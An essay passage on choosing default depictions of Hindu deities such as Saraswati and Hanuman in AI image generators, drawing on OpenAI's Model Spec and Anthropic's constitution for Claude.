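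Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) explained that it sets defaults because working out every answer from general principles is impractical and makes a model less predictable. Context can override the weakest defaults without an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Similarly, the words "for a museum" could override a default of drawing Saraswati in a sari.

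Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. If he is right, Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment than on a stated default in cases like this. Good judgment could handle unusual requests better than a rule, but users would find it harder to predict which Saraswati they would get.

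OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Its published guidance is therefore evidence of the company's aims, but researchers would still have to test its products to see what they draw.

### A default for the bare request

For Saraswati, the most defensible default is the form worshippers now commonly use, with a short caption naming the design and an easy way to get the older one. An undated request ordinarily means the current form, and showing it doesn't misrepresent the past. This default depends on evidence that the covered goddess is the common form among the product's users. If the prompt is in Bengali, pictures from Bengal would be a better guide than a national average, although the language alone doesn't reveal the user's religion or purpose.

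When a system can show several pictures without inconveniencing the user, it should include the carved form. It should ask the user a question only when the answer would change the picture and is likely to matter to them, as with an image for worship.

The same default would work less well for Hanuman. His gentle and angry forms are both in use, and some people associate the angry one with a political movement. Any single picture could seem to take a side, so a developer has a much stronger reason here to show both forms and let the user choose.
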